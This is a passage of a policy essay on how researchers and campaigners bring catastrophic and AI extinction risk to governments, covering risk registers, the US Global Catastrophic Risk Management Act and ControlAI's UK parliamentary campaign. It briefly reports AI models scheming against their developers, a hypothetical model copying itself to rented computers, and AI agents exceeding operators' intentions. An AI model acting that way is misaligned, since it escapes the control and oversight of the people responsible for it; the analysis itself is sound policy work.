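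Jared Brown, who runs the non-profit Global Shield, gave a good example of this when he testified to the US Senate's banking committee about the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry towards national needs. Brown (2025) told senators that global catastrophic threats were "the very worst crises our nation could face", put the possible damage in trillions of dollars and millions of lives, and presented the Act as a core tool for dealing with them. Because the committee was already considering the Act, it could address these threats without creating a new category of policy.

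Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes give more detailed advice in *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, a guide for researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and similar places. They interviewed six of the centre's researchers, a policymaker and a "science-policy broker" who connects academics with government, and ran a survey and a focus group. They value the ability to frame proposals "in a palatable way". They advise researchers to find out what interests politicians before meeting them, and to concentrate on a few members of Parliament instead of chasing many. Researchers advising the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, should follow a script. Anyone who asks for more money for one thing could also say what should get less. The guide's checklist includes whether researchers have shown politicians that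 a proposal will not lose them votes.

Some of this advice goes beyond presentation. Researchers who wanted to influence the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, began by looking for a weakness in the negotiations. They asked an expert on the process what they could realistically achieve, and held a workshop where each participant spoke for five minutes. They then wrote versions of their report for different readers. The guide also tells researchers to say plainly when a probability is only an estimate, so officials do not mistake it for the result of quantitative analysis.

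There is little evidence that any of this works. The guide's six case studies are all successes, and the people who described them worked for the centre. The centre takes credit for a parliamentary group on future generations and for inspiring a campaign for a bill, but neither is an adopted policy. Rios Rojas and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often cannot trace their influence, and advise them to ask what would have happened without their work. Neither the Cambridge nor the Johns Hopkins team compared officials who heard a moderate version of a risk with officials who heard an extreme one.

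### Getting onto the national risk register

A national risk register is a government's published list of major risks, rated by likelihood and impact. Listing a danger there is one of the main ways to make it part of routine government work, because ministries and local authorities can use the register to decide what to plan for. Officials choose a scenario for each hazard, estimate its likelihood within a set period and the harm it would do, and usually plot the results on a grid.

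The grid can be quite misleading. Suppose officials score likelihood from 1 (below 0.2 per cent a year) to 5 (above 25 per cent), and give the top impact score to anything that kills more than 1,000 people. They then compare a severe heatwave with the catastrophe described above:

| | Heatwave | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 20% | 0.1% |
| Deaths in the country if it happens | 2,000 | 800,000 |
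| Likelihood score | 4 | 1 |
| Impact score | 5 | 5 |
| Expected deaths per year | 400 | 800 |

The heatwave looks much worse on the grid, although the catastrophe has twice the expected death toll. The top impact score has no upper limit, so both events receive it even though the catastrophe would kill 400 times as many people.

In a 2023 paper in the journal *Risk Analysis*, the New Zealand researchers Boyd and Wilson demonstrated the problem with six invented risks. Two of them were close together in the high-priority corner of the grid, although one had 20 times the expected deaths of the other. Boyd and Wilson then varied the scenario (challenging or worst case), the period (one year or fifty), the discount rate used to reduce the weight of future harm (zero or 3 per cent) and the decision rule. The order of the six risks changed in seven out of eight analyses. Readers of a risk register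 seldom learn which of these assumptions officials chose.

Many assessments look less than five years ahead, which makes rare disasters seem less important relative to common ones. Over one year, the heatwave in the example is 200 times as likely as the catastrophe. Over fifty years, the heatwave is almost certain to happen and the catastrophe has a 4.9 per cent chance, so the ratio falls to about 20 to one. Short assessments understate growing dangers even more. If a technology will not be able to kill millions of people for another ten years, a two-year assessment will give that danger no weight, even if the best time to regulate the technology is now.

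Boyd and Wilson found hardly any global catastrophic risks in five national assessments. Norway's mentioned in one sentence that a large eruption could cool the earth by several degrees, then ignored the global consequences. Kevin Kohler reviewed nine assessments in the same year and found a similar gap. Switzerland and Britain had each estimated the chance of a volcano affecting them, but neither mentioned the chance of a very large eruption somewhere in the world, which is one in 625 each year and almost 8 per cent over fifty years. Such an eruption could ruin harvests everywhere. Pandemics did appear in national assessments, but COVID-19 was worse than the most severe pandemic scenario in most of them. According to Kohler, only Switzerland and the Netherlands had an impact category roughly large enough for it, and even those categories would not distinguish COVID-19 from something worse.

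Boyd and Wilson want governments to include these risks and to replace the grid with a ranking by expected harm, using an agreed type of scenario, time period and discount rate. They also propose a free online tool where experts and the public could debate the assumptions. They say none of this requires anyone to care about the distant future, because they estimate that several existential risks have a higher expected death toll than anything on the usual lists, even counting only people alive today and only the next year. They think arguments about future generations may even make it harder to get these risks assessed.

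However, a ranking by expected deaths depends heavily on probabilities that nobody knows well. Boyd and Wilson reply that governments already accept such uncertainty for ordinary hazards. The Swiss assessment put the yearly chance of a solar storm of a certain size at one in 80 in 2015 and one in 1,700 in 2020. Their reply is a fair defence of including uncertain risks, but a less convincing reason to rank them precisely. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the same risk could be near the top of the list or near the bottom.

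Boyd and Wilson write about extreme risks in the language of ordinary risk management, but their own government, New Zealand's, has yet to take their advice. In an earlier article, they proposed a central, apolitical body to oversee these risks. Boyd and Wilson (2025) found that a draft briefing on long-term hazards from the country's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet still concentrated on familiar local disasters and left out nuclear war, very large eruptions abroad and engineered pandemics. New Zealand is therefore a small piece of evidence against translating catastrophic risks into ordinary policy language as a strategy.

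### Britain's two-year horizon

The British register is based on a fuller document, the National Security Risk Assessment. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that this assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks with a likelihood below one in 100,000 a year. Ord's estimate of a one in ten chance of a catastrophe from AI this century would pass the likelihood rule, since spread evenly it is about one in 1,000 a year, a hundred times the minimum. The two-year limit is a bigger obstacle, as is the need to agree on a likelihood at all. Sam Hilton, a researcher who interviewed twelve civil servants, had already argued to a parliamentary inquiry, in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, that the assessment did not sufficiently explore risks that are hard to estimate or that combine low probability with high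 impact.

Mengesha and colleagues report that the British government classes AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a continuing pressure on society, and not as an "acute" one that could become a sudden emergency. They say the government's Resilience Action Plan of July 2025 offers another way to get AI risk onto the policy agenda, because it added a National Capabilities Assessment, which tests what the government is able to do. In 2026 the Cabinet Office led an assessment of all 23 of the country's response capabilities, which for the first time included a "red team" to look for weaknesses.

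This suits AI better, because nobody has to agree on a probability. Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself to rented computers. Officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what law would let that agency order the computers' owner to shut the model down. Mengesha and colleagues say the capabilities assessment is Britain's only current route to preparing for a sudden AI crisis. They add that no government body is responsible for working out which capabilities such a crisis would require.

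### The American law of 2022

The United States has gone further than most countries in making catastrophic risk an official responsibility. *Senate Report 117-254* describes a bill that would have created a committee of government agencies to study it. In December 2022 Congress passed a version of the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a larger defence law, and gave the job to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* uses the field's vocabulary. It defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would cause human extinction, and global catastrophic risk as the risk of events bad enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Its examples include nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes and emerging technologies.

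The duties are more ordinary. The Secretary must consult a long list of agencies and send Congress a report within a year, then another every ten years. Each report has to estimate the total risk over the next 30 years, list even very unlikely threats, and forecast whether the danger will rise or fall over the following decade. The Secretary must also add an annex to each of the government's main emergency plans on how to meet civilians' basic needs in a catastrophe.

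RAND, which does research for the Department of Homeland Security, prepared the first report (Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues, 2024). New Space Economy's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* lists the report's six hazards as AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. A shorter brief by Moon, LaTourrette and colleagues considers damage to ecosystems, social stability and human capability as well as deaths. The law required RAND's report by 23 December 2023, but Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* (2024) dates its publication to about the end of October 2024. If the department keeps to the ten-year cycle, Congress will not receive another until the 2030s, which may be reasonable for supervolcanoes but is far too slow for AI.

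There is little public evidence of what the government has done with the assessment, and it is unclear whether anyone has written the annexes. FEMA, which shares responsibility for them, has reported staff shortages and insufficient disaster funds, according to the Congressional Research Service, which also notes that proposals from a presidential review council and in a bill in Congress would shift more of the work to states. In late September 2026, FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, issued a memorandum on the agency's scope that essentially redefined "emergency management", according to *A Redefinition of "Emergency Management" Could Upend FEMA's Mission* (Gardner, 2026).

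A shift towards the states would work poorly for global catastrophes. After a hurricane, a state can borrow crews and supplies from its neighbours, but after a nuclear war or a worldwide harvest failure the neighbours would need them too. The Act has made catastrophic risk part of somebody's job, which is the aim of the strategy, but an overstretched agency can still give that duty low priority.

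### Pandemic preparedness as "biodefence"

In October 2026, health officials and drug-company executives at the World Health Summit in Berlin urged governments to treat pandemic preparedness as "biodefence", a core national security asset rather than optional health spending (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic 'Biodefence', Industry And Health Leaders Urge*). Budgets for global health and foreign aid were shrinking at the time, and countries had failed to agree on the part of the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement that covers sharing virus samples and the resulting benefits.

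Defence ministries buy equipment that they hope never to use, and people don't usually consider an unused missile a waste of money. These ministries also take hostile attacks seriously, and engineered pathogens are the biological danger that most worries specialists in catastrophic risk. The new label could therefore attract more money than "pandemic" does and direct attention to a more extreme threat.

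It could also change what the money buys. A defence ministry tends to focus on enemies, secrecy and protecting its own population, while sharing virus samples depends on trust between countries. Sassmannshausen notes that most outbreaks still begin when a disease passes from animals to people, and a defence ministry has no obvious role in inspecting poultry farms. The drug industry's international federation co-hosted the panel, and its members would probably gain from larger government orders for vaccines and medicines. This is a reason to ask which precautions would lose funding, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong. Cremer and Kemp warned in 2021 that the assumptions behind existential-risk research might be vulnerable to "securitisation and misuse".

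### Do ordinary measures cover the extreme case?

COVID-19 tested whether Britain's plans for a familiar risk, influenza, would also work against a less familiar one. Mengesha and colleagues note that an influenza pandemic was at the top of the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but that the preparations did not allow for people spreading COVID-19 without symptoms. Planners had prioritised the right kind of disaster, and the plan still failed against a different virus. COVID-19 was also far less deadly than the diseases that worry catastrophic-risk researchers.

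Co-benefits can steer money towards the wrong measures. Of two programmes that cost the same, one might save 300 people a year from ordinary disease and an expected 10 from catastrophes, while the other saves 50 from ordinary disease and an expected 400 from catastrophes. A treasury that counts only the everyday gain will choose the first, although the second would save 450 people a year in total against 310. The co-benefit argument works best when one programme does both jobs well, as disease surveillance may well do. It works less well for a grain reserve meant for one bad harvest, which would not feed a country through several years of weak sunlight.

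Mengesha and colleagues provide a rough test for AI. They collected scenarios involving loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks, then rated how much various government capabilities would help in each. They have rated only 13 of 65 capabilities so far and describe the results as illustrative. Joint action between countries and the ability to mobilise institutions quickly helped in the widest range of scenarios without doing serious harm, so these would be easy to justify on ordinary grounds. But they judged that mobilising institutions would change the course of the crisis in just 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for the ability to contain AI systems already in use, the highest share. The capabilities that only the existential scenarios required were all forms of containment, such as cutting off computing power. In some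 loss-of-control scenarios the government needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a partial set might achieve very little.

The pilot also suggests that translation suits some dangers better than others. Existing institutions could handle parts of the biological and cyber scenarios without special preparation, but they were much less able to cope with loss of control or concentration of power. Some remedies also can't be scaled down. A government might delay a profitable technology to prevent extinction, but it is very unlikely to do so to spare hospitals a difficult year. An official who has heard only about the strain on hospitals may also believe that a modest programme has dealt with the problem.

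This is essentially the objection of the Johns Hopkins interviewee who compared routine planning to preparing for a rainy day in Florida. The objection is serious, but researchers can use ordinary language without making the danger sound mild. The US Act requires planners to explain how they would look after civilians if several kinds of critical infrastructure were destroyed or out of action for a long time. Any emergency planner can understand that instruction, and it describes something far worse than a hurricane. A researcher can justify most of a programme by its everyday benefits, then request whatever the extreme case adds as a separately priced item. The treasury may well refuse that item, but it will know what the item would have covered.

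## Stating the extinction risk openly

Some campaigners tell legislators plainly that a technology might kill everyone, and ask them to say so in public. They refuse to translate the risk into more familiar problems, such as hospital capacity. They believe an official who has heard only about those problems cannot decide whether companies should be free to build a machine that nobody knows how to control, because nobody has put that decision to them. Almost all the recent evidence on this strategy concerns AI, and most of it comes from one British campaign.

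The first argument for openness is that legislators can't act on a danger nobody has told them about, and few have time to discover it themselves. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that 80 to 85 per cent of the British parliamentarians the campaign met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. An MP usually has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems. The situation seems no better in the United States, where Mass_Driver, a pseudonymous AI governance writer whom García Martínez quotes, met a congressional district office director who asked for something to help explain what a data centre is. Mass_Driver estimated that American AI governance has three researchers for every advocate, and thought this was backwards.

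Other legislators may know about the danger and keep quiet, because the first to mention human extinction risks looking ridiculous. Each one who takes a public position makes it safer for the next. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that a small change in how many others one person waits for can determine whether a whole group acts. In his example, adapted to legislators, a hundred of them are privately worried. One will speak out alone, another will speak once one colleague has, a third needs two colleagues, and so on up to the last, who needs ninety-nine. The first speech then leads all the others to speak. But if the legislator who needed one colleague needs two instead, nobody follows the first speaker, although private opinion has hardly changed.

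### The statement of May 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, note that hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

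The Center explained in a short preface that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks of AI. It wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously. The wording suits that purpose because it gives no probability, date or remedy, so people who disagree about all three could sign it. For the same reason, it did not commit signatories to anything, and the chief executives who signed it went on building more powerful systems.

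The public was fairly receptive. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70 per cent agreed with the statement, although only about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. It is easy to agree that something should be "a global priority". Surveys by Coleman and colleagues found wide agreement with even stronger wording, but this did not hold when people had to rank extinction against other issues. The statement has probably mattered more as a credential that campaigners can cite in meetings.

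### Forty-five minutes with a legislator

ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities and might escape human control. Its backers include Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began briefing British parliamentarians in late 2024. García Martínez, who leads this work, had briefed more than 70 by mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about the same share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest were members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

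By February 2026 the campaign had roughly doubled. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, counts 140 introductory briefings, 14 of them with staff only. MPs made up 42 per cent of the sample, peers 35 per cent and members of the devolved legislatures 22 per cent. Many meetings came from unsolicited emails and persistent reminders, so the sample consists largely of people willing to spend 45 minutes on the subject.

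Two ControlAI staff usually attend. They begin by handing the parliamentarian the 2023 statement and letting them read the list of signatories. One remarked, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." The staff do this because a listener would ask a stranger to prove the claim that AI could cause extinction. They then explain what worries the signatories. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but an AI system learns from data, and its developers do not fully understand the result. The staff may describe an experiment in which AI models schemed against their developers' intentions, and point out that a bridge or a new drug has to meet safety standards before the public uses it. They also bring press cuttings and opinion polls, including one in which 87 per cent of the British public wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release.

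At the end they ask the parliamentarian to support a campaign statement publicly. The statement says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, that specialised AI has benefited science and medicine, and that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Signatories ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. Because the statement attributes the extinction warning to others, signatories do not strictly have to say that they share it. They do not ask for a ban, although ControlAI wants one and has moved its conversations towards it as support has grown.

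Before the campaign started, several MPs and staffers told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". By May 2025, one in three of the parliamentarians García Martínez had met had agreed to sign. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed, including a former AI minister and a former defence secretary (Booth, 2025, *Scores of parliamentarians push for curbs on most powerful AI*, *Guardian*).

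García Martínez concludes from this that two or five discouraging opinions are a small sample, and that a campaigner should want much more evidence before giving up a central message than before changing a minor one. After a parliamentarian interrupted an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", García Martínez began mentioning practical next steps earlier. The pitch also has to be simple enough for an MP to repeat to constituents, and the same for every party, because politicians compare what they have been told. García Martínez found that a politician's background, such as training in computer science, affected a meeting more than party did.

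Much of this resembles the advice that Rios Rojas and colleagues gave to Cambridge researchers, except that they were more willing to soften the message. García Martínez will compromise on policy design but not on using the word "extinction".

García Martínez also says that the first ten signatures were the hardest. The next thirty or forty came steadily, briefing by briefing, and then supporters began to introduce colleagues and the message spread "faster and faster". Granovetter's example would predict this, but the published totals fit it only partly. By May 2025, one in three of 70 parliamentarians had signed, or about 25. The total then grew by about 11 a month to reach 100 by early December, and by roughly five a month to reach 125 in early May 2026. Fortune (2026) was still reporting "more than 125" at the end of July. The most willing people may already have signed, or ControlAI may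 have shifted from collecting signatures to using them.

### From a statement to a bill

Supporters soon raised the subject in Parliament. In a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026, one peer asked the government to protect humanity from the risks of superintelligence, "including extinction" (official record, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 3 February Luciana Berger, a peer who leads the campaign with ControlAI, asked when the government expected superintelligence to arrive. The minister replied that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Getting a minister to say this on the record is a modest achievement, but quiet work on hospital plans would not produce it.

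In the longest of these exchanges, on 29 January, Lord Hunt thanked ControlAI for its support and asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. Five of the ten backbench and opposition speakers favoured some kind of moratorium or prohibition, and hardly any of the other five dismissed the danger (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, thought a moratorium would be unenforceable and preferred an ethics commission and consultation on compulsory safety testing. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term while Donald Trump was president. Lord Markham accepted that a risk of 10 per cent or so would be "pretty significant", but worried more that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build superintelligence first if the West stopped.

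These peers chose to attend, so they aren't a representative sample of the House. Still, they went on to disagree about remedies after the word "extinction" came up, which officials in earlier interviews had feared might end the conversation. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, praised the government's AI Security Institute, defended regulating most AI at the point of use, and declined to speculate about new legislation.

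In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with ControlAI's help, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. It would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, more than ten MPs from several parties support it. The power resembles the containment measures that Mengesha and colleagues found necessary only in existential scenarios. Such measures are hard to justify by everyday benefits, but openness about extinction risk can at least get them drafted.

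Sobel went further on 8 September by introducing the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by ControlAI. Its stated purpose is to prevent the development of superintelligence in the United Kingdom. According to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the bill would restrict work that could lead to superintelligence and create criminal offences, with large fines or prison as possible penalties. It would also oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. The prohibition would apply to AI that could seriously damage national security by displacing, bypassing or disabling the human authorities.

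That definition does not mention extinction, and neither does the one in the amendment. Sobel argued for the bill mainly by calling superintelligence a "national security threat", as the campaign statement does. ControlAI talks about extinction in briefings, but when it asks for legislation it uses national security, a category that ministers already recognise, so its success with legislators can't be credited to openness alone.

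Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government refused, but *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that it was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks.

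### What a list of supporters can prove

In a 2026 assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. By 5 May 2026 ControlAI had 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About 48.5 per cent of the politicians who were not already supporters agreed after a meeting. Roughly three full-time staff did the briefings. The assessment concludes that ControlAI recruited about as fast as any campaign in the comparison, with fewer resources, and that it deserves more funding.

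The assessment is not fully independent. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on a draft. They disclose this and give enough figures for readers to try other comparisons. Their headline figure for ControlAI combines MPs with peers, who never face voters, and devolved politicians, who cannot vote on a Westminster bill. The 93 Westminster signatories split almost equally between the two Houses, so about 46 were MPs. Counting only MPs gives a less flattering result:

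| Campaign | MPs | Period | MPs per year | What they agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 months | 35 | Sign a statement on superintelligence |
| Zero Hour | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 | Support a climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | 87 | Support a referendum on EU membership |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | Sign a motion for a climate law |

The 16-month period starts in December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September. Counting from then would reduce ControlAI's rate to about 28 MPs a year.

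On the other hand, ControlAI started with a subject that few politicians had heard of. Parliament had already declared a climate emergency when Zero Hour began, and before the People's Pledge existed, 61 per cent of the public already wanted a European referendum. Friends of the Earth, which ran the Big Ask, had at least 120 staff, a coalition of more than 100 organisations and about 200,000 people writing to their MPs. Its campaign also asked less of MPs, since adding a name to a parliamentary motion takes almost no effort. ControlAI still kept pace with Zero Hour, which is impressive for such an unfamiliar issue.

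A list of supporters proves that some politicians will put their names to a statement about extinction, which many insiders had doubted. It is much weaker evidence of what they believe or what they would give up for the cause. Granovetter's example is a reason for caution, because a long list can come from politicians copying each other, and many can be privately worried even when the list is short. Support can also shrink. The Conservative Environment Network, another of the eight, had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election.

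A list also cannot show that the campaign caused what happened next. AI improved rapidly over the same months, and García Martínez acknowledges that visible harms such as sexualised deepfakes made some parliamentarians want to learn more. Sobel introduced the bill a day after the AI minister told Parliament about AI agents that had exceeded their operators' intentions (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). If the government adopts a narrower law, it will be hard to separate ControlAI's influence from that of the incidents.

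Most of the signatories also have little say in the decision. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author found records of 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its allies, and about one between a minister and ControlAI. They note that the comparison is uneven because ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers, while companies concentrate on ministers. Concentrating on backbenchers also limits the campaign, since ministers decide which bills get enough time to pass.

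### An audience that already agreed

In March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence. Its co-author Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes and then discussed the argument with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised objections to it. They surveyed the audience before and after, and could match both sets of answers for 89 people.

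Agreement with the 2023 statement rose from 93 to 96 per cent in a group of 89, a net gain of about two people. Only six had not agreed beforehand, so no more than six could have been converted. The share who agreed strongly rose more, from 73 to 85 per cent. But the audience had chosen to spend an evening hearing about human extinction, so their answers can't show how a sceptical minister would react.

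Participants also estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity, assuming that companies proceeded largely unimpeded. These answers had more room to change. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent; 29 people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who said they had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

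If most legislators are newcomers too, this result is mildly encouraging for ControlAI. But there was no comparison group, and people answered the same questions just after a talk by one of the study's authors, so they may have felt expected to give higher answers. Kestin and Soares list this social pressure and the self-selected audience among the study's limitations. They also did not survey people again later, so the effect may have faded within a week.

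A higher estimate of the danger may not change what people want done about it. In the experiments by Coleman and colleagues, which are a better test of persuasion, thinking harder about the stakes did not make people more willing to put extinction prevention ahead of schools or hospitals. However, the participants were members of the public, and the exercises were not campaign messages.

Comparing openness with translation directly would require randomly assigning similar legislators to hear about either extinction or ordinary security, then recording what they did some months later. ControlAI gives everyone much the same pitch, so its results cannot show which approach works better. Its sample is also too small to detect anything but a large difference reliably. Even if its 140 briefings were split evenly between two messages, the gap would have to be something like 36 per cent agreeing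 in one group and 60 per cent in the other. Varying the wording of invitation emails would be easier, since a campaign can send far more of those.

### Credibility, party politics and despair

The most common worry about extinction warnings is that they make the speaker look unserious. To counter this, ControlAI relies on the reputation of famous scientists, and the signatures suggest that this often works. Some parliamentarians suspect that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investment. García Martínez replies that Hinton left Google to speak freely, that Bengio is a scientist, not a company head, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to warn the public. This is a good answer to the charge of hype, though sincere experts can still be wrong.

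Politicians can also distort expert opinion when they cite it for authority. Lord Strasburger told the Lords that most AI researchers in a 2022 survey saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. In the 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, 1,321 researchers answered a question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and their median answer was 5 per cent. The median depends on the question asked, and 5 per cent is still alarming, but a minister's adviser could use the gap to discredit the speech.

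Attaching dates to the danger also puts credibility at risk. The Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake planned to use a Commons debate on 19 November 2026 to call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, quotes him citing an engineer's warning that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence within this decade. Voters will be able to check that, and if the early 2030s are uneventful, politicians who supported the campaign may feel that it misled them, even if the danger is only delayed.

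Another fear is that an open fight about extinction will split legislators along party lines, with each side opposing whatever the other proposes. This has not happened so far in Britain, where Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians all signed the letter to Burnham. Avoiding a split may be harder in the United States. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until the government has guidelines in place. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes both men as leading progressives. Earlier that month, Sanders had attacked "Big Tech oligarchs" while promoting the idea. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the position does not fit neatly on the usual left-right spectrum,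 but Republicans may still find it harder to support a ban that they associate with Sanders.

Extinction warnings can also leave people hopeless. One defeatist reply to ControlAI was that governments haven't managed to remove videos of suicides from the internet, so they could hardly control something as powerful as superintelligence. García Martínez sees this as a reason for governments to act before a technology is released, since nobody can uninvent it afterward. That argument is sound, but it won't reassure someone who doubts that governments are competent.

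Supporters in the Lords offered precedents instead. Lord Hunt cited the Chemical Weapons Convention and a British committee that proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only two days. Lord Clement-Jones cited the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Lord Markham objected that superintelligence would be much easier to hide than nuclear weapons, which had spread to North Korea despite requiring enormous, visible facilities. Sobel's bill partly answers this objection by requiring the government to seek an international ban, but verifying a ban requires some way to detect violations.

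### Signatures without a law

Critics can also point out that the campaign has collected many names but has not led to any legislation. The government opposes Sobel's bill, and according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), private members' bills without government support have little chance of becoming law, though MPs often propose them to raise awareness. So far the campaign has changed what some legislators say, and perhaps the parliamentary agenda, but no policy has been adopted as a result.

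ControlAI regards the signatures as an early stage in a sequence that runs from a briefing to a signature, then a public statement, and eventually an amendment or a bill. The letter to Burnham is the best evidence for this, because its signatories asked for an outright ban, much more than the original statement requires. The Big Ask shows that such a sequence can end in a law. The government included a climate bill in its programme 18 months after that campaign began, and Parliament passed it in 2008. But 64 per cent of MPs had signed the motion for that bill by the end, while only about 7 per cent supported ControlAI's statement in May 2026.

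## Preparing proposals for the next crisis

Some researchers doubt that any message, mild or alarming, will achieve much before a crisis. They would rather spend the years beforehand drafting a proposal, getting to know the officials who would handle it, and finding a department that could carry it out.

Governments give them good reason to think this way. Several of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees thought so too, and the anthrax letters of 2001 seemed to support their view. In a 2023 House of Lords debate, Lord Arbuthnot, who had chaired an inquiry into extreme risks, said he would expect "a dusty answer" if he asked the Chancellor to take money from schools and hospitals to prepare for something the world has never seen.

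After a disaster, the same Chancellor may need something to announce within weeks. In Kingdon's theory, people then have an advantage if they have already defined what a new law would cover, decided who would enforce it and estimated its cost.

Preparation also lets researchers make more ambitious proposals. A researcher who translates a risk into everyday terms has to propose something a treasury would fund in an ordinary year, but a plan for use after a disaster can be as large as the danger requires. Officials also have little to do in the meantime, since they can keep a researcher's contact details without being convinced of the risk.

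### From event to policy

An event has to pass through four steps before it changes policy, and the process can fail at any of them.

1. *People notice it.* In 2015 a cyberattack cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security world remember it. In 2021 an attack on the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, did no physical damage, but the company shut its pipeline, drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved.
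2. *They blame the right cause.* Scientists and governments still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory, and the two explanations call for different precautions.
3. *Somebody has a suitable proposal.* It has to fit the event, and officials have to trust the people offering it.
4. *The government acts before interest falls.* A proposal that needs a new agency or a long negotiation may arrive too late.

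Suppose, for illustration, that there is an 80 per cent chance that people notice an accident, a 60 per cent chance that they then blame the right cause, a 30 per cent chance that a suitable proposal exists, and a 50 per cent chance that the government adopts it in time. Multiplying these gives about a 7 per cent chance of a new policy. If researchers prepare enough to raise the chance that a suitable proposal exists to 90 per cent, the chance of a new policy triples to about 22 per cent. Even if a suitable proposal were certain to exist, the chance of a new policy would be only 24 per cent, because the other three steps could still fail.

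The accident also has to happen. If there is a 50% chance of one in the next ten years, the researchers' work adds about 7 percentage points to the chance of a new policy in that decade. That may be well worth a few salaries, but the improvement is modest and the wait may be long. Preparation can also help with the other steps. Investigators can arrange access to evidence before an accident, and a department that already knows it is responsible can act sooner.

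### A parliamentary group changes course

The best-documented attempt to use COVID-19 in this way comes from Britain's All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations. An all-party group is a set of MPs and peers who meet to discuss a subject, with official status in Parliament but no formal powers or public funding. Cambridge students set this one up in 2017 with support from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and it had its first paid staff in 2019. While Parliament was preoccupied with Brexit, the staff organised events, researched long-term policymaking and supported a bill to create a commissioner for future generations.

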